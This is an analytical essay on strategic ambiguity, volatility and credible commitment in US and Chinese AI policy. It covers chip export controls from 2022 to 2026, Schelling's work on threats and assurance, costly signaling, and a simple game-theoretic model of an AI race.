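# Strategic ambiguity or clear commitment in national AI policy, and what each does to an AI race

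## What ambiguity, commitment and race stability mean

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a rival unsure what one would do in a given case. A government makes a credible commitment when it makes a pledge that others believe it will keep. Strategists have argued about the merits of each since the early nuclear age, mostly about threats of war. The United States and China now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), for instance when Washington decides which chips Chinese companies may buy, or when either government tells the other what it would do with a large lead. Each has reason to fear the other gaining such a lead, and what it expects of the other affects how fast and how carefully it builds AI.

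In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip in China for the "indefinite future", as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reported. Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it the licenses would be granted. An official in Beijing planning the next five years of Chinese computing that summer could read the reversal as a bargaining move, as a sign that Washington never cared much about this chip, or as the result of a quarrel inside the administration that might go the other way by autumn. Building on American chips makes sense if they will keep coming, but otherwise it takes time away from developing domestic substitutes. Does this uncertainty make the official more cautious or less?

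### Four kinds of uncertainty

People often use "ambiguity" for any situation in which a rival doesn't know what to expect. The word covers at least four kinds of uncertainty, which can't all be resolved in the same way.

Strategic ambiguity in the strict sense requires a government to keep its aim stable and hide how it would respond. The standard case is Taiwan. For decades the United States has declined to commit itself on whether it would defend the island, hoping to discourage both an invasion by Beijing and a declaration of independence by Taipei. When Xi Jinping asked directly in May 2026, Donald Trump says he answered, "I do not talk about that". Intentionally or not, this is also an AI policy, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running advanced AI models (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).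 A Chinese planner estimating how a blockade would affect the world's supply of AI chips also has to guess how the United States would respond.

Strategic ambiguity has a long history in the Taiwan Strait. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes how President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles used it over Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland. They announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on the island, depending on whether they judged the attack to be the prelude to an assault on Taiwan itself. Schelling distinguishes this deliberate ambiguity from the unavoidable kind, which exists because nobody can define a commitment in exact detail. A pledge never to use AI to threaten another country's survival would have plenty of unavoidable ambiguity, even if the government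 making it were sincere.

Volatility is the frequent reversal of a stated policy. The H20 episode is one example. Another is the US Commerce Department's rule of January 2026, which moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial (officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them) to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A volatile policy may be clear on any given day, but the rival can't tell how long it will last. A government can reverse itself to keep others off balance, or because different officials won the argument in different months, and the two look much alike from abroad.

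Vagueness means having no settled position, or stating one too loosely for anyone to test. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers and would give the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had published no regulation to that effect, as Fortune (2025) reported. The policy had been announced, but companies had no published rule to follow.

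Capability secrecy concerns what a state can do rather than what it would do. A government could be frank about its intentions while hiding its best models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, shows why capability secrecy matters even to an honest government. If the government promises that its AI systems lack some threatening capability, the promise reassures an adversary only if the adversary believes it of the systems it knows about and also believes that there are no others. Ruling out a secret data center might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country, which would be intrusive.

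A plain statement of intent would end the ambiguity over Taiwan. It would do nothing about a hidden model and much less about volatility, because a rival that has seen several statements lapse will discount the next one.

### Threats need assurances

Deterrence is preventing an action by threatening to punish it or to make it fail. Assurance is convincing a rival that it will not come to harm if it holds back. Schelling argued that a threat is weak without an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" can stop somebody only if that person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of Schelling's book, makes the same point about coercion in general. The pain has to depend on what the victim does, because a victim who expects it either way has no reason to comply.

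If Beijing believes that Washington will cut off China's supply of chips as soon as it can, whatever Chinese laboratories do, the threat of a cutoff gives those laboratories no reason to slow down and may give them a reason to hurry. Schelling describes the military version of this in his discussion of surprise attack, where an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more incentive to do what one hoped to deter, and to do it sooner.

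He did not conclude that a government should always be clear. Keeping an enemy guessing can help by making it prepare its defenses less well, or simply by making it more anxious. But ambiguity has a drawback when a government uses a threat to get the enemy to behave in a particular way, because the enemy then has to know what would satisfy the government.

How serious that drawback is depends on another of Schelling's distinctions, between deterring somebody from starting something and compelling somebody to act, which he called "compellence". Whoever makes a deterrent threat can simply wait. The threat itself defines the line, and each day that the opponent doesn't cross it and isn't attacked confirms the assurance that goes with the threat. A compellent threat needs a deadline and some definition of how much is enough. It also needs an assurance that compliance won't simply bring a second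 demand, which is hard to give in advance. Schelling notes that getting an opponent to stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence.

Lessons from nuclear deterrence should be applied cautiously to an AI race. Nuclear deterrence aimed to prevent a discrete event that had not happened yet, whereas AI development is already under way in both countries. "Do not invade" is also a clear demand, while "slow down" leaves open how much, by when, and who measures it. Assurance therefore matters more in an AI race.

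### What makes a promise or threat believable

Assurances are easy to give, so others can learn little from them about a government's intentions. A government that means to exploit its lead has every reason to promise restraint, just as one that means to hold back will. A costly signal is an action that does inform others about intentions, because the government has to give something up to take it or to go back on it.

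The idea comes from the Cold War, when the United States had to persuade others that it would fight for distant interests. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, credits Schelling with the solution, that states gain credibility by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating "audience costs", the punishment they would face from voters and other observers at home if they failed to follow through. They sink costs by spending up front, for example by mobilizing troops.

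For two decades most scholars worked with those two mechanisms. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that they differ in when the signaler bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the signaler does later. Each property can take two values, which makes four combinations, including two that the literature had not been discussing.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
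|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Money that a state spends on building a military base abroad |
| Installment cost | Later, in one payment or many | No | The upkeep of that base |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: the state offsets some of the cost by keeping its word | Assets in escrow that a state gets back if it honors a promise |

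Real signals usually combine more than one type. Mobilizing troops costs money immediately, but it also ties hands, because it improves the odds in any war that follows and embarrasses a leader who then backs down. Installments are weaker when a state can stop paying them, as it often can. Unless stopping is impossible or carries a heavy penalty, an installment is itself a promise to keep paying, and Quek observes that it may need some hand-tying to support it. This problem is important for a government with a record of reversals.

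Quek also tested whether people respond to the four signals. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed land. Each saw one kind of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a signal that cost 2 was no more convincing than one that cost 0, and only a cost of 10 made a difference. Reducible costs already helped at 2. This last result is encouraging for anyone designing a modest first step, but the test favored reducible costs because X got everything back if it followed through. The subjects were also judging a threat between two imaginary countries, so the experiment doesn't show whether a foreign ministry would judge an American promise about AI in the same way.

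Signals of restraint differ from signals of resolve in how a state recovers a reducible cost, which matters for the table. Quek's example of such a cost is a bomb shelter, which a state pays for now and which reduces the harm it would suffer in a later war, making its threat to fight more believable. In Patell and Guest's version, the state recovers its outlay by *not* exploiting its advantage. They doubt that sunk or installment costs can signal restraint, because an aggressive state would willingly pay them too.

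### Race stability

An AI race is stable to the degree that rivals have little reason to cut safety effort, speed up or attack first. Safety effort is the share of time, money and talent that developers put into making systems reliable and controllable before using them. Speed is how fast they advance capabilities. The incentive for preventive attack is a rival's reason to strike, by sabotage or war, before the other side becomes too strong to resist.

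Patell and Guest are mainly worried about attack. Their concern is that a government might come to expect an American "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so, and might judge even a risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to prevent it. They mention only in a footnote that the same fear could make foreign developers more reckless as they try to keep pace. (They also think it quite possible that no such advantage is achievable. A rival's belief that it is achievable would be enough to cause trouble.)

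The incentive to attack can reinforce itself. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a forum post on an earlier book by Schelling, illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom will probably die if the other draws first. Even if neither wants a fight, one has reason to shoot if he suspects that the other suspects a shot is coming, because the other may then draw first. If each could still retaliate after being hit, most of the reason to shoot first would disappear, and the standoff could last indefinitely.

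The three measures need not move together. A complete and permanent chip embargo might slow a rival's laboratories, which counts as an improvement on speed, but also persuade its generals that they can never catch up by building and should consider military action instead. A rival that feels safe from attack might still cut corners on testing to win a commercial market. A claim that a policy "calms the race" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure the policy is supposed to affect.

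### A small game of holding back

Suppose two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or to race. This model isolates the role of expectations, but it leaves out that real states choose repeatedly and can partly watch each other, and that companies build most of the AI. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
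|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, and the worst is to hold back while the other races. Let *p* be the probability, in the first state's estimation, that the other will hold back. The expected payoffs are then:

- Holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. A state that sees a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back 2.4, even though the outcome it most prefers is for both to hold back. At 80 percent it will hold back, because the payoffs are then 2.8 for racing and 3.2 for holding back.

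In this game, a policy reversal that lowers a rival's estimate from 80 percent to 60 starts a race that neither side wanted. But clarity isn't always better, because its effect depends on what the first state intends and what the rival already believes. If the first state fully intends to race and credibly says so, the rival's estimate falls to zero and the rival races too. If it keeps quiet and leaves the estimate at 70 percent, the rival holds back, since its expected payoff is 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing.

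The threshold also depends on the payoffs. It is as high as 2/3 because falling behind is so bad. If a state that held back alone could count on a payoff of 1 instead of 0, say because it trusted the winner not to abuse the lead, a probability of 1/2 would be enough.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing alone beats mutual restraint. One would expect this if the race were more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance did more to raise the chance of winning. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, so holding back would pay only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which is impossible because *p* would have to be at least 2. Even a state that is certain of the other's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold rises gradually with the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is *T*, the threshold is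 2/(6 − *T*), which is 2/3 when *T* is 3, 0.8 when *T* is 3.5 and 1 when *T* is 4. When *T* is above 4, no probability is high enough for holding back to pay.

Better information therefore doesn't help in the second game, because hotlines, inspections and sincere speeches can all push *p* toward 1 without changing either state's choice. Patell and Guest make the same distinction between a purely informational problem, which would vanish if states fully knew one another's motives and capabilities, and an incentive to renege, which calls for changing the choices themselves. One way to change them is a deposit worth 2 that a state forfeits if it races while the other holds back. This lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 back to 3 and restores the threshold of 2/3, so each state's choice again depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If a state instead forfeits the deposit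 whenever it races, the payoff for mutual racing also drops, from 2 to 0, and holding back is the better choice at any *p* above zero.

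## What governments have said and done on AI, 2022 to 2026

In that game, a state's best evidence for estimating *p* is usually what the other government has done so far. For the United States, this means mainly the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports. China has put less in writing. The two presidents also met three times in 2026, and their governments don't always describe the results the same way.

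### The first chip controls, 2022 to 2024

The American controls began on October 7, 2022, when the bureau released a rule restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Parts of it took effect at once, six days before its official publication in the Federal Register. A lawyers' summary on JD Supra called the rule complex and far-reaching for both foreign and American companies. The bureau issued it as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency put a rule into force before collecting public comments. Most later American measures took the same form.

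Under the controls, exporting a chip to China requires a license if the chip exceeds certain technical thresholds. Nvidia therefore began making chips for the Chinese market that fell just short of them, with slower chip-to-chip connections. On October 17, 2023, the bureau released new thresholds that covered those chips too. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), the new rules kept the license requirement for all of China and closed loopholes in it, and the press expected further updates at least once a year. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits.

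When the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected and clarified these rules the following spring, it again said their purpose was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips that matter for military advantage. Up to this point the rules had changed often, but their aim and direction had stayed the same.

The two governments also began talks on AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

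### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, most of the world could buy limited quantities, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy at all. The bureau also added a control on the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep those numbers private.

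The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Companies had until May 15 to comply, or until January 2026 for some provisions.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to a Morrison Foerster note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

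The press release did not repeal the regulation, which stayed on the books for another eighteen months. On February 26, 2026, the bureau sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The bureau's published agenda had said the rule would rescind parts of the Biden framework and replace it with a "more streamlined" one. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the bureau withdrew the rule about two weeks later. The bureau did not formally repeal the framework until November 19, 2026, as part of a rule about overseas data centers. In the meantime, companies couldn't be sure which parts of the framework still applied, because some restated older guidance that the administration had not disowned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final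 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as a continuing lack of clarity.

### The H20 and the ownership rule

The H20's status changed much faster. The license requirement, the assurance to Nvidia and the announcement of the revenue share all came between April and August 2025.

On September 30, 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule extending its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies or organizations on the list. The list names foreign companies and organizations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a license. The rule was meant to stop a listed company from buying these goods through a subsidiary under another name.

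This rule lasted about six weeks. Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of October and agreed on a trade truce. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the ownership rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. China suspended for a year some export controls it had announced that October on rare earths (metals that chipmakers and weapons makers need). Unlike the H20 reversal, the suspension of the ownership rule came in a published notice with an end date, which would matter to a planner in Beijing.

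### The H200

On December 8, 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. The H200 was well above the limits that had applied until then. The January 2026 rule that moved it to case-by-case review gave the sales a legal basis, and this time the government's share got one too. A presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers. (The chips come from Taiwan, and the rule requires a testing stop in the United States before they go on to China.)

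Beijing was unenthusiastic about H200 imports. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officers had told shipping agents the chip could not enter the country, and that officials had summoned technology companies and told them to buy it only when necessary. The government published neither instruction as a rule. Before the end of the month, Reuters reported that the government had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Chinese companies that wanted H200s in early 2026 therefore had to guess at both American and Chinese policy, and Chinese policy was less clear.

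Few sales followed. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It is less clear what they agreed on AI. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, but his remark, reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), did not specify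 what that consensus was.

Chinese and American officials next discussed AI in September, during trade talks in which they were also negotiating tariffs. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. On the American side, Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

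Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. He said publicly that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control". Trump, by contrast, had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he would maintain his long-standing opposition to guardrails. At the UN Security Council a year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

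Both governments published lists of what the summit had achieved, and the items on AI nearly match. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet lists the same two items, but it puts the next exchange "by" November and uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese list has "AI". The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The American wording doesn't confine the talks to superhuman systems, because Trump has told the whole US government to write "super intelligence" for any AI.

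Neither list has any detail about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American laboratory lost control of a model for an afternoon and then recovered it, for example, it is unclear from the published terms whether Washington would have to notify Beijing.

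The Chinese ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The leaders also extended the 2025 trade truce by two months. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs in any of this. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

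### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure. The ministry said the draft would leave most AI technology free to export and would help prevent misuse.

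The list is still a draft, but exporters of the technologies on it must register in advance until the final version comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Foreigners can learn much more from the draft than from the customs instructions of January, since they can read it and see what it leaves out.

### The American rule on overseas data centers

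Under American export controls, a Chinese company needed a license to buy advanced chips, even for a subsidiary abroad, but it had always been able to rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data center in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length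 of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so a data center can rent roughly 760 of them to these companies before reaching the limit. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

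The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports. A third part requires factories that make advanced chips to other companies' designs to presume that such a chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The bureau removed some of the ways of doing so when the designer comes from a restricted country.

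The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated November 15. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect on publication, on November 19. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described a 90-day period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licenses. In the rule itself, the period is narrower and applies to data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to the companies in question before publication. To continue, they have to obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which the rule's opening summary doesn't specify. Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day period,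 with conditions.

Morrison Foerster judges that the industry had expected some of these changes and not others, and notes that the bureau made contestable claims about the legal status of data centers that had served Chinese customers. The firm sees a clear trend toward tighter controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the rules on what Chinese companies may rent and where chips may go, but it describes the H200 poorly, since Chinese companies could buy a much better American chip in November 2026 than two years earlier.

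According to an unusual line in the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although it appeared under Commerce's name. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Asked about those differences in an interview after the rule came out, he played them down and said all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. He added that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license.

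### Shenzhen and after

The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The meeting was warm, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi told Trump that keeping up the momentum depended mainly on taking concrete action on what they had already agreed.

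Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should step up contacts, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's appeal to both countries, not as a joint agreement like the one on military decisions that Bessent described.

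Bessent also described the agreement's scope in different ways during the same interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would break the first version but might well be consistent with the other two. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race, and in the same conversation urged American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

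A fourth meeting should follow in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts the two governments have been negotiating are not final, and the truce's future also seems to depend on that meeting.

Other governments have started to propose their own terms. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" for this purpose, which Britain will pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has prioritised the compact over a British AI law. It would need the support of the American administration, which has so far refused global rules.

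### Sorting the moves

The table classifies each of the main moves as a commitment or as one of the kinds of uncertainty. A move counts as a commitment if a government has published a rule or made a pledge definite enough for others to notice if it goes back on it. The label doesn't imply that the commitment is credible or that Congress will write any of it into law. Several classifications are arguable, including that of the H20 reversal, which somebody in Washington may have intended to keep Beijing uncertain. Only the answer on Taiwan clearly fits the strict definition of strategic ambiguity.

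| Date | Move | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | The US restricts chip sales to China, then tightens the limits | Commitment | Published thresholds and one steady aim |
| January to May 2025 | The US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, then announces that it won't enforce it | Volatility | A new administration drops the policy two days before companies have to comply |
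| May 2025 to November 2026 | The US leaves the rule on the books and promises a replacement | Vagueness | Companies can't tell which parts still count |
| April to July 2025 | The US requires licenses for the H20, then promises to grant them | Volatility | A reversal within three months |
| August 2025 | The US announces a 15 percent share of chip sales to China | Vagueness | An announcement with no published rule behind it |
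| September to November 2025 | The US extends the Entity List to subsidiaries, then suspends the change | Volatility | A reversal after six weeks, although with a stated end date |
| September 2025 onward | The US rejects global governance of AI | Commitment | A public position that it has kept |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The US allows H200 sales, case by case and with a 25 percent charge | Volatility | Reverses the presumption of denial, though with published terms |
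| January 2026 | China discourages H200 purchases, then approves some | Vagueness | Unpublished instructions that seem to change within weeks |
| May 2026 | Trump declines to tell Xi whether the US would defend Taiwan | Strategic ambiguity | A long-standing aim and a response kept hidden on purpose |
| September 2026 | The US and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Commitment to talk, vagueness about the channel | Matching texts and a date for the next exchange, but no definition of an incident |
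| October 2026 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Commitment, in draft | A published list with stated exemptions, which may still change |
| November 2026 | The US restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies | Commitment | A binding rule with a numerical threshold, though officials decide each license case by case |
| November 2026 | Bessent reports an agreement on human control of military AI | Vagueness | Several versions of its scope, and a different account from China |
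| November 2026 | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact | Vagueness, so far | A list of subjects that other governments have yet to turn into terms |

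## The case for keeping rivals guessing

The Trump administration has openly defended uncertainty as a bargaining method. In April 2025, while its tariffs were unsettling financial markets, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the president creates "strategic uncertainty" and that certainty is "not necessarily a good thing in negotiating" (PBS News, *Bessent defends Trump's 'strategic uncertainty'*, 2025). Three weeks later he argued that with too much certainty other countries "would play us in the negotiations" (Ma, *Scott Bessent says tariff uncertainty is a tactic*, 2025).

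Bessent was talking about tariffs, and he expected the uncertainty to narrow as governments made deals. Scholars had argued for ambiguity earlier, mostly in the study of war, and were more careful about when it works.

### Deterrence without provocation

A state that shows it has dangerous weapons may deter an attack, but it may also provoke sanctions, an arms race or a preemptive strike, while showing it has none may invite an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models how a state might avoid this dilemma by keeping others unsure. In the model, a small power that may or may not have built advanced weapons chooses whether to admit inspectors, and a big power then decides whether to attack.

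Suppose a big power gains 10 by attacking a small state that is unarmed and loses 20 if the state is armed. If the state is armed with probability *q*, the expected payoff from attacking is 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*, which falls to zero when *q* reaches 1/3. So if three small states look alike from outside and one of them has weapons, attacking any of them is no better on average than leaving it alone, and the weapons protect the two unarmed states as well.

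The doubt also changes how much a weapon benefits the state that builds it. Suppose an attack does 30 units of harm to an unarmed small state and 20 to an armed one. Of every ten possible leaders of the big power, five would never attack, one would always attack, and four are opportunists who attack when they would gain from it.

- With inspections, an unarmed state faces a 50 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 15. An armed state has to fear only the leader who always attacks, so its expected loss is 2. A weapon is worth 13.
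- Without inspections, if there is enough doubt to hold back the opportunists, every state faces the same 10 percent chance of attack. A hidden weapon helps only by making that attack less costly, so it is worth 10 percent of 10, which is 1.

A state whose weapons program costs 5 will therefore build under inspections and refrain without them. The doubt still needs some basis. In the model, it exists because some states find the program cheap and some leaders want weapons for worse purposes, such as sharing them with terrorists. Those leaders also give an ordinary armed state a reason to keep quiet, since a big power that learned of its weapons might think its leader was one of them.

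The result holds only when the cost of arming is neither too high nor too low. In this example, if a weapon cost more than 13, no ordinary state would build one even under inspections, so ambiguity would gain nothing. If it cost less than 1, every state would try to build one anyway, and an opportunistic big power would rather know which had succeeded. The result also requires committed attackers to be rare. If six leaders in ten would attack regardless, a hidden weapon would be worth 6, and the state whose program costs 5 would build it after all.

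Ambiguity also leads to mistakes, as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who no longer had weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s. He refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

This model concerns doubt about what a state has, so it supports hiding capabilities more directly than hiding intentions. The first calculation also applies to intentions, since a one-in-three chance that a capable state will retaliate deters as well as a one-in-three chance that a state is armed. The second doesn't, because doubt about what Washington intends gives Beijing no substitute for having its own AI. AI also fits the model's cost condition poorly. Baliga and Sjöström leave out benefits of a weapon such as prestige, but AI's commercial and scientific benefits are large enough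 that a country would build it for those alone. This objection applies to deliberate ambiguity even when the government practicing it is steady.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

A government can't easily make others believe that it will do something ruinous to itself, such as start a nuclear war. Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, describes one solution in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". The government takes a step that could lead to war by accident or through a local commander's decision, and lets its opponent decide whether to live with the risk. The opponent doesn't have to believe that the government would start a war on purpose, because even a small risk of war can outweigh the gain from the move it is considering. If the opponent would lose 1,000 from war and gain 10 from the move, any risk above 1 percent is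 enough to make the move not worthwhile.

A related argument is that a rival that knows exactly where the line is can go right up to it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Schelling on how an aggressor can "begin his intrusion on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then enlarge it by degrees. If the rival doesn't know where the line is, it may stop further back.

Chip controls have had this problem from the start, since Nvidia designed chips for China to fall just short of the published limits. Under the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers, an operator has an incentive to rent 750 H200s to Chinese companies and stop there. If officials had kept the threshold secret, a cautious operator might have stopped at 300, but a bolder one might have rented out 2,000 and reasonably said that nobody had told it not to. Deliberate ambiguity has this drawback, as does erratic policy.

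A government can avoid much of this problem by being clear about what it forbids and vague only about how it would respond. "If you steal our model weights, you will regret it" is a clear demand with an open-ended threat. It meets Schelling's requirement that the victim understand which behavior will bring on the harm, because that requirement applies to the demand.

The risk must also rise when the rival crosses the line and fall when it withdraws. In a military crisis, moving forces forward and back can do this. It is hard to see what would do it in an AI race. The obvious candidate is the danger that somebody loses control of a hastily built system, but a country that slowed down would still face that danger while the other kept racing. Finally, the rival has to believe there is some chance of a response. Deliberate ambiguity can meet this condition if the government has a record of acting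 when it said it might, but a government that has dropped several threats will find it harder.

### Restraining two parties at once

By refusing to say whether it would defend Taiwan, the United States aims to restrain both Beijing and Taipei, an approach called "dual deterrence". According to *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuo, 2023), supporters credit the policy with decades of peace and with keeping the United States out of a war it didn't want.

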